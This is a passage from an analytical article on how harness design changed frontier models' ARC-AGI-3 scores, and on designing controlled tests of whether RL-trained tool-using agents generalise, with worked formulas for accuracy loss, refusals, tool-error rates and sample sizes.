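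An average of 0.50% is very low. Completing the first level of a five-level game at human speed earns 6.7% for that game, so an agent that did this in four of the 55 games and failed everything else would score about the same.

OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The results in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cover office work, law, coding and everyday tasks, but not ARC-AGI-3.

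### How the two harnesses differ

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. These are part of the model's visible replies. Models also produce private reasoning before each reply, but OpenAI found in July that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

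The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold only about 42 grids, even without any notes. That may be too few for a single late level, since the sixth level of the game vc33 takes about 50 actions.

The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets too long, the harness replaces earlier material with a summary (compaction).

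OpenAI tested these two changes on GPT-5.6 Sol before ARC Prize adopted them. On the public games, the model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, while producing about a sixth as many output tokens. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got beyond the first level with the official harness, and Sol now completed all six. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two changes, so we don't know how much each contributed. The company also has an interest in showing its model at its best, but ARC Prize later measured a similar effect on hidden games with Astra:

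| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

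The Standard runs probably left most games unfinished, so slower play alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the harnesses. ARC Prize counts only 167 cases in which both harnesses solved the same game at the same reasoning effort, out of a possible 480 if it ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six settings. The adapter runs completed nearly everything on the hidden games, which suggests that the Standard runs account for most of the shortfall. Slower play could in principle produce a large gap because the score squares the action ratio. An agent that completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%.

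### Better memory or a familiar interface

Each score can be read as a measure of a whole system, the model plus its harness. On this reading, the relevant score is 99.9% for a developer who uses OpenAI's own context management and 62.7% for one who connects Astra to a minimal harness. This reading is useful in practice, but it doesn't explain why the scores differ.

The simplest explanation is memory. The Standard harness removes information that the model had already worked out, whereas human testers could remember their own thoughts. In the 167 cases that the model solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, as we would expect if the model no longer had to reinterpret the game on every turn.

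The loss of private reasoning may also explain an odd result in the table: with the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning but 17.5% at low effort. With reasoning switched off, anything the model works out has to appear in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that work may go into private reasoning, which the harness discards. ARC Prize does not explain the result, so this is only a possibility.

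But unfamiliarity could also have contributed. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised, as in its products. A history with the reasoning removed is then a distribution shift, and a model that could always rely on its private reasoning had less need to learn to write good notes. OpenAI adds that it had previously traced low scores on another public benchmark to the same cause, a generic harness that dropped reasoning messages.

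Without its usual memory in the Standard harness, Astra developed a compact notation for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize found these notes more precise than those of other models. This may be one reason why Astra did so much better than Sol under the same restriction.

The two explanations are hard to separate because removing the reasoning both takes away information and creates an unfamiliar condition. OpenAI could separate them by training two copies of a model, one with its reasoning retained and one with it discarded, and testing both copies under both conditions. The loss could then be split as it was for search engines. The gap between the two copies, each tested under the condition it was trained for, would be the value of the extra memory, and the rest of the loss would be due to unfamiliarity.

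At maximum effort, Astra scored 35.9 points lower with the Standard harness than with the adapter. If a copy trained without retained reasoning scored 90% with the Standard harness, unfamiliarity would account for 27.3 of those points and memory for the other 8.6. If it scored 65%, unfamiliarity would account for only 2.3.

OpenAI could also run a version of this test that needs no training, by giving Astra the same reasoning as plain text notes in a format it does not normally use. If its score stayed near 99%, that would show that the information matters more than its form. Outsiders cannot run this test on Astra because they cannot read its private reasoning.

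A result for Claude Opus 5 is weak evidence that harnesses raise scores by providing memory or other help. Strands Agents, which develops software for building agents, reports 99.95% with its own harness, compared with the official 30.16%. If Anthropic did not train the model with that harness, familiarity with it cannot explain the improvement. However, the higher score is the vendor's own claim and probably comes from the public games, since ARC Prize does not generally release the hidden ones. The public games are easier and available to anyone designing a harness.

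### When developers know the format

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting that would make a system's benchmark score misleading. Task-specific overfitting means preparing the system for particular public games. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing it for this type of game in general, either by training it on many imitations or by putting suitable strategies into the harness.

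Scores on the public games are easy to inflate with prior knowledge of the games. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports that a smaller model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42 when it could use notes that a stronger model had written while playing the same games. The smaller model's weights did not change, so the improvement shows the value of knowing a game beforehand and is little evidence of the model's ability to work out a new one. ARC Prize therefore never includes public-game scores on its official leaderboard.

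Harnesses can overfit too. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses with access to only three games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. A harness from Duke University lets the model search its past moves by running code. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, which shows that the model could read the grids and play well with suitable help, despite its official score of 0.50%. On another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness, so help designed around a few games may be useless in others. ARC Prize reports that one entrant in the 2026 competition similarly found that tests on public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones.

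Training on imitations of a benchmark's tasks is harder to detect. A developer can have a model write new tasks, attempt them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful attempts, then repeat this until the training tasks cover most of what the benchmark might contain. ARC Prize believes that this happened, by accident or design, with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static grid puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched numbers to colours as the puzzles do ("Green (3)", "Magenta (6)"), although the prompt neither named the benchmark nor gave the colours. This is good evidence that the training data contained such puzzles, but it does not show that anyone generated them in bulk.

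The same could happen with ARC-AGI-3. Developers have been able to study its format since the preview in July 2025, more than a year before Astra's result. ARC Prize does not say in its analysis of Astra whether the model trained on similar games, and neither the score nor the examples of its play can show whether it did.

Hidden games still rule out memorised solutions, the simplest explanation for a model's success. The semi-private set carries a small risk of leakage, because ARC Prize has to send its frames through the companies' APIs. Leakage aside, a model that completes these games has worked out rules it had not met in that combination. This is generalisation to new games within a known format, comparable to ToolLLaMA's use of new tools from the same marketplace.

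Whether the skill extends beyond these games depends on how the model acquired it. All the games share the grid, the keys and the tutorial level, so a model trained on thousands of imitation games could learn habits that suit them all, such as trying each key once at the start. Those habits might be of little use elsewhere, as with the small agents whose gains mostly stayed in their training environment. If Astra had no such training, its score would be much stronger evidence of a general ability to learn from interaction. The most useful test would compare two versions of one model, one trained on imitation games and one not, in unfamiliar environments that do not use the ARC format.

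Outside the benchmark, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone and won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training cutoff. These games have ordinary interfaces and, unlike those in ARC-AGI-3, use words and numbers. They are also sequels or remakes, so the model may have read a great deal about their predecessors.

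### What ARC Prize and OpenAI conclude

In April, ARC Prize planned to keep special harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model, not the human work of preparing it for the games. It also expected the best general ideas from harnesses to eventually become part of the companies' own models and APIs. Retained reasoning and compaction arguably fit that description, since OpenAI uses both in products unrelated to the games.

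Since September, ARC Prize has published both kinds of score with separate labels. It still uses the Standard harness to compare companies, and says that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those minimal conditions. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to complete the games. However, the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, assuming it covered each of the 55 games once, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

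ARC Prize calls the result a step change in the abilities of frontier models but does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. They therefore include none of the failing tools or unreliable documents that caused trouble for other agents.

OpenAI presents the 99.9% as evidence that Astra has saturated the benchmark. In its July article, it recommends comparing models with retained reasoning and compaction because these settings match real use in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. That is a good reason to use them to predict Astra's performance in those products, but a weaker one for a company that plans to run the model in its own harness, where the loss under the Standard harness may be more relevant.

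Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and suggested that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time. It also cites critics who attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. For ARC-AGI-3, that explanation does not match ARC Prize's description of the adapter, which changes what the model can remember. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, raises a better objection in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He accepts that the system is impressive and builds symbolic models of the games, but says the key unknown is how robust that ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and the best performance where a program can check the answer.

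## How to build a test that reveals poor generalisation

Each experiment described so far failed to rule out at least one alternative explanation, usually because it lacked a comparison. This section designs a test that includes those comparisons for one hypothetical case. A developer has used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about places. The agent searches a frozen collection of travel pages and has twelve tools for looking up coordinates, distances and ticket prices. Customers will connect it to their own search engines and tools, so the developer needs to know how much of the trained skill will carry over.

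### Fix the claim and list what training held constant

To be testable, a claim that an agent generalises must specify the change in environment, the measure of performance and the loss that would refute the claim. For example, the developer might claim that the agent's accuracy falls by less than five percentage points when a customer renames a tool or replaces the search engine. The developer needs to set this threshold before the first run, because it is easy to justify a larger loss after seeing the results.

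The next step is to list everything that stayed the same throughout training. For this agent, the list would include:

- the wording of the instructions and the style of the questions
- the names, order, parameters and descriptions of the tools
- the error messages and the format of the replies
- the search engine, the number of passages per search and the date of the documents
- the harness and its limit on the number of actions
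- the fact that every question had an answer.

The harness and the limit on the number of actions are both easy to overlook. Changing the harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an early version of a study of five environments, allowed 5 turns per task when training on SearchQA and 30 when training on ALFWorld, but 20 in every test. So even an agent tested in its own training environment had a different turn limit than in training.

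The developer then decides which items to vary. Any item that stays fixed in the test limits what the developer can claim. For example, if every test uses the same harness, the results don't show how well the agent would work for a customer who uses another one.

### Change one factor at a time, then several together

The main part of the test runs the same tasks in the original environment and in versions that each change one thing. For example, one version renames a price tool, another replaces the search engine, and a third makes a distance calculator fail. It helps to include several degrees of each change. The price tool's new name, for instance, could be a synonym, a random identifier or a familiar name with a new meaning.

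Replacing a whole environment makes it much harder to find the cause of a drop in performance. For example, the BabyAI agent scored low in WebShop, and the two environments differ in three of the five properties that Xi and colleagues use to describe them.

Single changes can still miss failures that occur only in combination. An agent may cope with a renamed tool because it can look up the same fact by searching, and cope with a poor search engine because it has the tool. If both change, it has neither route. With $A_{00}$ for accuracy in the unaltered environment, $A_{10}$ and $A_{01}$ for accuracy with each change alone, and $A_{11}$ for accuracy with both, the interaction is

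$$I=A_{11}-A_{10}-A_{01}+A_{00}.$$

Suppose accuracy is 80% with no change, 78% with the renamed tool, 75% with the poor search engine and 60% with both. If the separate losses of two and five points simply added up, accuracy with both changes would be 73%, so the interaction is −13 points.

Six possible changes give 64 combinations, too many to test them all. The developer can test the pairs most likely to occur together, plus one version that resembles a customer's complete system.

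Changing more of the environment does not necessarily make a test harder. In one experiment, Lv and colleagues moved their agents from looking up addresses to medical registration, with new requests, tools and replies, but kept the order in which one lookup leads to the next. The RL agent's accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 87.8%, though the SFT agent's fell from 82.3% to 59.2%. The RL agent lost 27 points when only the price tool changed, keeping its name but taking on a new meaning. The medical version had no such conflict between an old name and a new description.

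### Keep some disturbances secret

A developer who knows every disturbance in the test can train the agent on close imitations of them. The agent may then pass without being better prepared for other changes. This may have happened with ToolEVO, whose agents practised following the same type of hint that appeared in the test.

New examples of a known disturbance may not reveal poor generalisation, because a developer who knows that tools will be renamed can train on thousands of random names. The organisers should therefore keep some kinds of disturbance secret. For example, they could publish the tests for renamed tools and redirecting error messages, but hide one in which a tool returns distances in miles or a search returns only the first page of results.

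Someone other than the developer should hold the secret part of the test and report only total scores, since detailed results would show the developer what to train on. Each use also reveals a little of the secret part, especially if the model runs on the developer's own servers. After a few rounds of testing, the organisers can publish the old disturbances and write new ones.

### Mix solvable and unsolvable tasks

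If every task has an answer, the test doesn't penalise an agent for always guessing. The test therefore also needs tasks that the agent should decline, and the agent should not be able to tell them apart from the others by superficial features.

An agent could learn to treat an error message as a sign that a task is unsolvable. If a tool fails only in unsolvable tasks, the agent can get a perfect refusal score by giving up at the first error. Each failure should therefore appear in two versions with the same message, one where another tool can do the job and one where no available tool can. The test should also include unsolvable tasks that produce no error, such as a request for the distance between two places that names only one of them.

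This pairing would help to interpret the results of PAFT, the training method that raised the refusal rate after fatal errors to above 99%. Lv and colleagues tested PAFT agents on errors that suggested a replacement and on errors with no workaround. They did not publish results for PAFT agents when a spare tool was available but the error did not mention it. An agent that had learned to refuse after every error without a suggestion could have achieved the same scores.

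### The base model under the same change

A changed environment may be harder for any model, so a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that training made the agent fragile. To account for this, the developer runs the base model in the same harness, with and without the change, and subtracts its drop in accuracy from the trained agent's drop.

This example uses numbers from the experiment in which the price tool's description forbade its old use. Lv and colleagues summarise the change as −29.8% for the base model and −50.4% for the SFT agent after 800 steps, each relative to the model's own score with unaltered tools. The table gives both these relative changes and the changes in percentage points, calculated from the detailed results.

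| Model | Unaltered tools | Familiar name, old use forbidden | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the unaltered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.3% | 20.6% | 8.8 | 29.8% |
| SFT agent | 82.3% | 40.8% | 41.5 | 50.4% |
| RL agent | 91.4% | 64.3% | 27.0 | 29.6% |

The SFT agent lost 50.4% of its original score and the base model lost 29.8%, a difference of 20.6 percentage points. In absolute accuracy, the SFT agent lost 41.5 points and the base model lost 8.8, a difference of 32.7 points. Both measures link SFT to greater sensitivity to this change.

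Whether the RL agent looks less robust than the base model depends on how the loss is calculated. The RL agent lost 18.3 more points of accuracy but almost the same share of its score. A model that starts at 29% cannot lose 41 points, so comparing points makes a weak model look robust. Comparing shares can also mislead, because the few tasks that the base model solves may be the easy ones that never need the altered tool.

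A fairer comparison would use only tasks that both models solve in the unaltered environment. These tasks have to be chosen from one set of runs, and accuracy on them measured in another. Otherwise, because some of the chosen successes were lucky, accuracy will fall on the next run even if the environment stays the same.

The price tool was the worst of the three cases. Averaged over all three tools, the base model lost 28.9% of its score and the SFT agent lost 39.5%, so the SFT agent's extra loss was about half as large as with the price tool alone. A developer who reports only the most damaging change should say so.

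The SFT agent lost more accuracy than the base model when the tool was altered, but it still answered 40.8% of the tasks correctly, almost twice the base model's 20.6%. It is therefore still the better choice for someone who only needs correct answers to solvable questions.

After SFT, the model was worse than the base model at declining impossible tasks. Correct refusals after fatal errors fell from an already low 12.2% to 0.2%. Gains elsewhere in the accuracy table would not reveal this loss. A user who might act on a distance the model invented could reasonably prefer the less accurate base model, or choose to use neither model.

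### Check that the altered task is still solvable

A disturbance can accidentally make a task impossible, in which case the agent fails because of a fault in the test. For instance, a new tool description might leave out a required parameter, or a replacement corpus might lack the only page with the answer.

To check that a tool task can still be solved after the change, the organisers can write a program that follows the new descriptions and reaches the reference answer. The program must use only information available to the agent. For search tasks, a person or another model can try to answer from the evidence in the altered corpus. The organisers should check the tasks meant to be unsolvable in the same way, in case another route to the answer remains.

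*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two further checks from experimental science: a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and positive controls, which have a known effect. For the travel agent, the null test is a second set of runs in the unaltered environment, and any difference between the two sets is noise. A positive control could remove a tool that many tasks need. If accuracy does not fall, either the scoring is faulty or the tasks do not depend on that tool.

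The test also needs comparison runs without tools, to find the questions the model can answer from memory. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that HotpotQA should not be used to evaluate search agents without this comparison.

### Measure retrieval separately

When the search engine changes, the developer needs to know whether the agent failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. Let $f$ be the share of tasks in which the agent retrieves the necessary evidence, $a$ its accuracy on those tasks, and $g$ its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

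$$A=fa+(1-f)g.$$

Suppose the agent finds the evidence in 80% of tasks with the old engine and 60% with the new one, while $a$ stays at 90% and $g$ at 10%. Accuracy then falls from 74% to 58%, and the whole loss comes from retrieval.

The agent may still be partly responsible, because $f$ depends on its queries. To separate the agent's effect from the engine's, the developer can save the queries from the old runs and send them to the new engine. If these queries find the evidence in 60% of tasks and the live agent also finds it in 60%, the agent has not adapted to the weaker engine. If the live agent finds it in 75%, it has made up for most of the difference by searching again or rephrasing its queries.

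### What to measure

#### Accuracy and the change from the baseline

Absolute accuracy is the share of solvable tasks that the agent completes correctly. The change from the baseline can be a difference or a ratio:

$$D=A_{\text{altered}}-A_{\text{unaltered}},\qquad R=\frac{A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{unaltered}}}.$$

An agent whose score falls from 80% to 60% when its environment changes has a difference of $D=-20$ points and a ratio of $R=0.75$. The developer should report both scores as well as $D$ and $R$, because an agent that performs equally badly in both environments has a perfect ratio. Kirk and colleagues' generalisation gap has the same problem.

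*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio to measure robustness to tool failures, altered interfaces and reworded requests, and caps it at 1. The cap prevents a chance improvement from counting as extra robustness, but it also biases the average of many results downwards. If a change has no real effect, about half the measured ratios will fall below 1 by chance, while those above 1 count only as 1, so the average suggests a small loss.

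#### Tool errors and repeated failures

The tool error rate is the number of invalid calls divided by the number of all calls:

$$\text{TER}=\frac{N_{\text{error}}}{N_{\text{total}}}.$$

Six invalid calls out of 40 give an invalid-call rate of 15%. An agent that stops using tools makes no invalid calls, so the rate needs to be read alongside accuracy and the number of calls.

The test also needs to measure each agent's error rate before the change. When Lv and colleagues added "1" to the name of the price tool, the error rate was 17.3% for the SFT agent and 10.0% for the RL agent. The accompanying ratios imply rates of about 0.5% and 9.9% with the original name. The new name therefore caused almost all of the SFT agent's errors and hardly any of the RL agent's.

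To measure how an agent handles repeated failures, the test can use Lv and colleagues' adaptation score. A run scores $e^{-(n-1)}$ if it adapts after $n$ invalid attempts and zero if it never adapts. If one run adapts after one invalid attempt, another after two, and a third never does, the average score is 0.46.

An agent that avoids the broken tool from the start has $n=0$, which would give a score of 2.72 under the formula, so such runs should be counted separately. The formula should also apply only to permanent failures. Repeating a call once after a temporary timeout is sensible, but it would cut the agent's score by almost two thirds.

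#### Refusals and false refusals

The refusal rate covers unsolvable tasks, and the false-refusal rate covers solvable ones:

$$\text{RR}=\frac{\text{unsolvable tasks refused}}{\text{all unsolvable tasks}},\qquad \text{FR}=\frac{\text{solvable tasks refused}}{\text{all solvable tasks}}.$$

An agent that refuses 90% of unsolvable tasks and 10% of solvable ones looks good compared with one that refuses everything, but its usefulness depends on how common unsolvable tasks are. If 50 of 1,000 requests are unsolvable, the agent correctly refuses 45 of them and wrongly refuses 95 of the 950 solvable ones, so about two thirds of its refusals are mistakes.

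#### Success on every repeated run

A customer who runs the same task every day needs an agent that succeeds each time. If $p_t$ is the probability of success on task $t$, the chance of succeeding on all of $k$ independent runs, averaged over $T$ tasks, is

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^k.$$

Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both have 80% accuracy, but over five runs the first agent has a $\text{pass}^5$ of 33%, compared with 80% for the second.

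When a task's true success probability is unknown, we can estimate the chance that $k$ runs all succeed as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, where $c$ is the number of successes in $n$ runs. For example, six successes in eight runs give an estimate of 36% for $k=3$.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency differently, by averaging $(2p_t-1)^2$ over the tasks. The first agent scores 0.36. The second scores 1, as does an agent that always fails. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

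#### Cost

An agent may keep its accuracy only by doing much more work. Rousseau and colleagues combine the text an agent reads, the text it writes and its searches into one total, measured in tokens. The average total per correct answer rose from 18,100 tokens with good documents to 75,700 with degraded ones. This increase reflects both longer runs and fewer correct answers, so a test should also report the average per run, which rose from 10,900 tokens to 20,500.

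### How many tasks the test needs

A small test can easily miss a loss that matters. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller gives the standard errors needed to compare two sets of scores. For independent samples, a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

tasks in each condition. For a fall from 50% to 45%, this is about 1,560. The search-engine comparison on Bamboogle had 125 questions.

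Using the same tasks in both conditions usually reduces the number. If the outcome changes on a share $d$ of the tasks, in either direction, the requirement is roughly

$$n=\frac{7.85\,d}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

With $d=0.2$, this gives about 630 tasks, the same figure as for Bamboogle. If the two outcomes were unrelated, they would differ on about half the tasks, and pairing would not reduce the number of tasks needed.

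*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for paired successes and failures. The test uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. If $b$ tasks went from success to failure and $c$ went from failure to success, the statistic is $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$. For example, if $b = 65$ and $c = 35$ in a test of 600 tasks, the success rate falls by five percentage points and the statistic is 9, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

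Subtracting the base model's loss from the trained model's requires more data, because both measurements contain error. If 20% of each model's outcomes change and the two models' errors are independent, detecting five percentage points of extra loss takes about 1,260 tasks. Testing both models on every task under twelve environment changes and one unaltered condition takes almost 33,000 runs. Rousseau and colleagues made 33,600 runs in *DeepStress*, so a test of this size is feasible, at least in simulation.

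The developer can reduce the number of tasks needed by choosing ones that require the altered tool. If only a third of the tasks require it, a 15-point loss on those tasks appears as a five-point loss overall. If all of them require it, the test could detect a fall from 50% to 35% with about 170 independent tasks per condition.

Repeated runs and reworded versions of one task do not count as new tasks. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, answering each question four times halves the variance of the average score, and no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds. On one reading test, treating related questions as independent made the standard error about a third of its correct size. The standard error calculation should therefore group all versions of a task together.

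Miller also advises against setting a model's sampling temperature to zero just to reduce noise. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, so setting it to zero changes the agent's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. Lv and colleagues tested at zero temperature, so their results do not show how consistently the agents would perform under ordinary sampling.

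With twelve tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% if the tests are independent and no change has any effect. The analysis therefore has to correct for the number of tests. When *evalci* (2026) made such a correction to a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

A non-significant result does not prove the developer's claim either. To support a claim that the loss is less than five points, the whole confidence interval must lie below five. With 630 paired tasks and $d=0.2$, the 95% margin is about 3.5 points, so a measured loss of one point would support the claim, but a loss of two would leave it undecided.

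### Test several training checkpoints

The developer should test several saved versions of the agent, because robustness can keep changing after ordinary accuracy levels off, as it did for the SFT agent with the reversed lookups. This table shows the RL agent's results in Lv and colleagues' sandbox when the price tool returned a bare error and a spare tool was available.

| RL training steps | Accuracy, unaltered tools | Accuracy, price tool fails | Adaptation score |
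|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 54.0% | 31.7% | 0.35 |
| 80 | 73.6% | 44.8% | 0.38 |
| 160 | 81.8% | 40.6% | 0.21 |
| 240 | 91.5% | 54.0% | 0.16 |
| 280 | 91.4% | 54.3% | 0.15 |

Accuracy with the broken tool rose throughout training, but the adaptation score fell by more than half after step 80. Later agents solved more tasks overall but were slower or less likely to change their approach. A developer who looked only at the final version would miss this trade-off.

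Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the final test would overstate its performance, because the highest score is likely to be partly luck. The developer should choose the checkpoint using a separate set of disturbances and use the secret test set only once. The developer should also repeat the training rather than rely on checkpoints from the same run. Three runs with different random seeds would give at least a rough idea of whether the method regularly produces the extra loss.

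### Live or simulated services

Live services have realistic faults, but they are expensive to use and can change between one agent's test and the next, as happened when ToolBench decayed.

A simulated service is repeatable only if it always gives the same reply to the same call, and a language model may not do this. Simulation can also change the size of an effect. *CuSearch* (2026) tests a training method that learns more from attempts with many searches. The method gained 11.8 points with a retriever simulated by a language model, 5.1 with a real search service and 5.0 with a fixed corpus. *CuSearch* attributes part of the larger gain to the simulator's more varied results.

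Local training may nevertheless transfer well to live services. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) trained two copies of an agent that handles images and text, one with a local copy of Wikipedia and the other with live Google search, and kept all other settings identical. The copy trained on live search had a 1.88% advantage in average accuracy over five benchmarks, but local training was 13.1 times faster. This comes close to the controlled comparison missing from the earlier studies of web training, although each copy trained for only one pass through the data.

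For the travel agent, the main test should use a fixed corpus and tools whose replies come from a program. The organisers can record real timeouts, empty results and error messages and replay them at chosen points, so that every agent faces the same faults. They should replay these faults exactly as recorded, whereas the simulator in *StableToolBench* tidied them up.

A smaller live test can then show whether the results hold outside the simulation. The trained agent and the base model should attempt each task at nearly the same time, in random order, so that an outage affects both. Lv and colleagues' check with a real mapping service is a useful example, although it covered only one tool.

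### What the reported experiments left out

The table applies this design to the main experiments. Many lacked two or more controls, and the last column gives the missing control that most limits the conclusion.

| Experiment | What it varied | What it held fixed | Main missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, search engines | Engine in training and in testing | Base model, training method and, except with Google, the corpus | Untrained model with the same engines |
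| Zhao and colleagues, missing documents | Completeness of the corpus | Base model and questions | Repeated training runs |
| Coelho and colleagues, snapshot to live web | Stage of training | Base model, tools and live test | Copy trained on the live web |
| Rousseau and colleagues, *DeepStress* | One quality of the documents at a time | Questions and search limit | Documents with several faults at once |
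| Qin and colleagues, ToolBench | Novelty of the tools | Marketplace and form of documentation | Equally difficult requests at each level |
| ToolEVO | Names, parameters and reply formats of APIs | Data collections and outdated instructions | Errors that do not suggest the new API |
| Lv and colleagues, sandbox | Mostly one tool, rule or type of reply at a time | Base model and test database | False refusals and repeated training runs |
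| Xi and colleagues, five environments | The whole environment | Base model and training algorithm | Separate changes to knowledge, observations and actions |
| Stanford student project, action list | List of valid actions in training | Base model, tasks and settings | Test where the untrained model had performance to lose |
| *Paying Less Generalization Tax* | Training environment and irrelevant text | Starting model and test environments | Added text that never varies |
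| Du and colleagues, CodeGym | Presence and method of training | Base model and outside tests | Same number of tasks from fewer environments |
| Mehta and colleagues, office tasks | Before and after training | Base model and benchmarks | Separate results for SFT and RL |
| ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra | Harness | Model and hidden games | Copy trained without retained reasoning |
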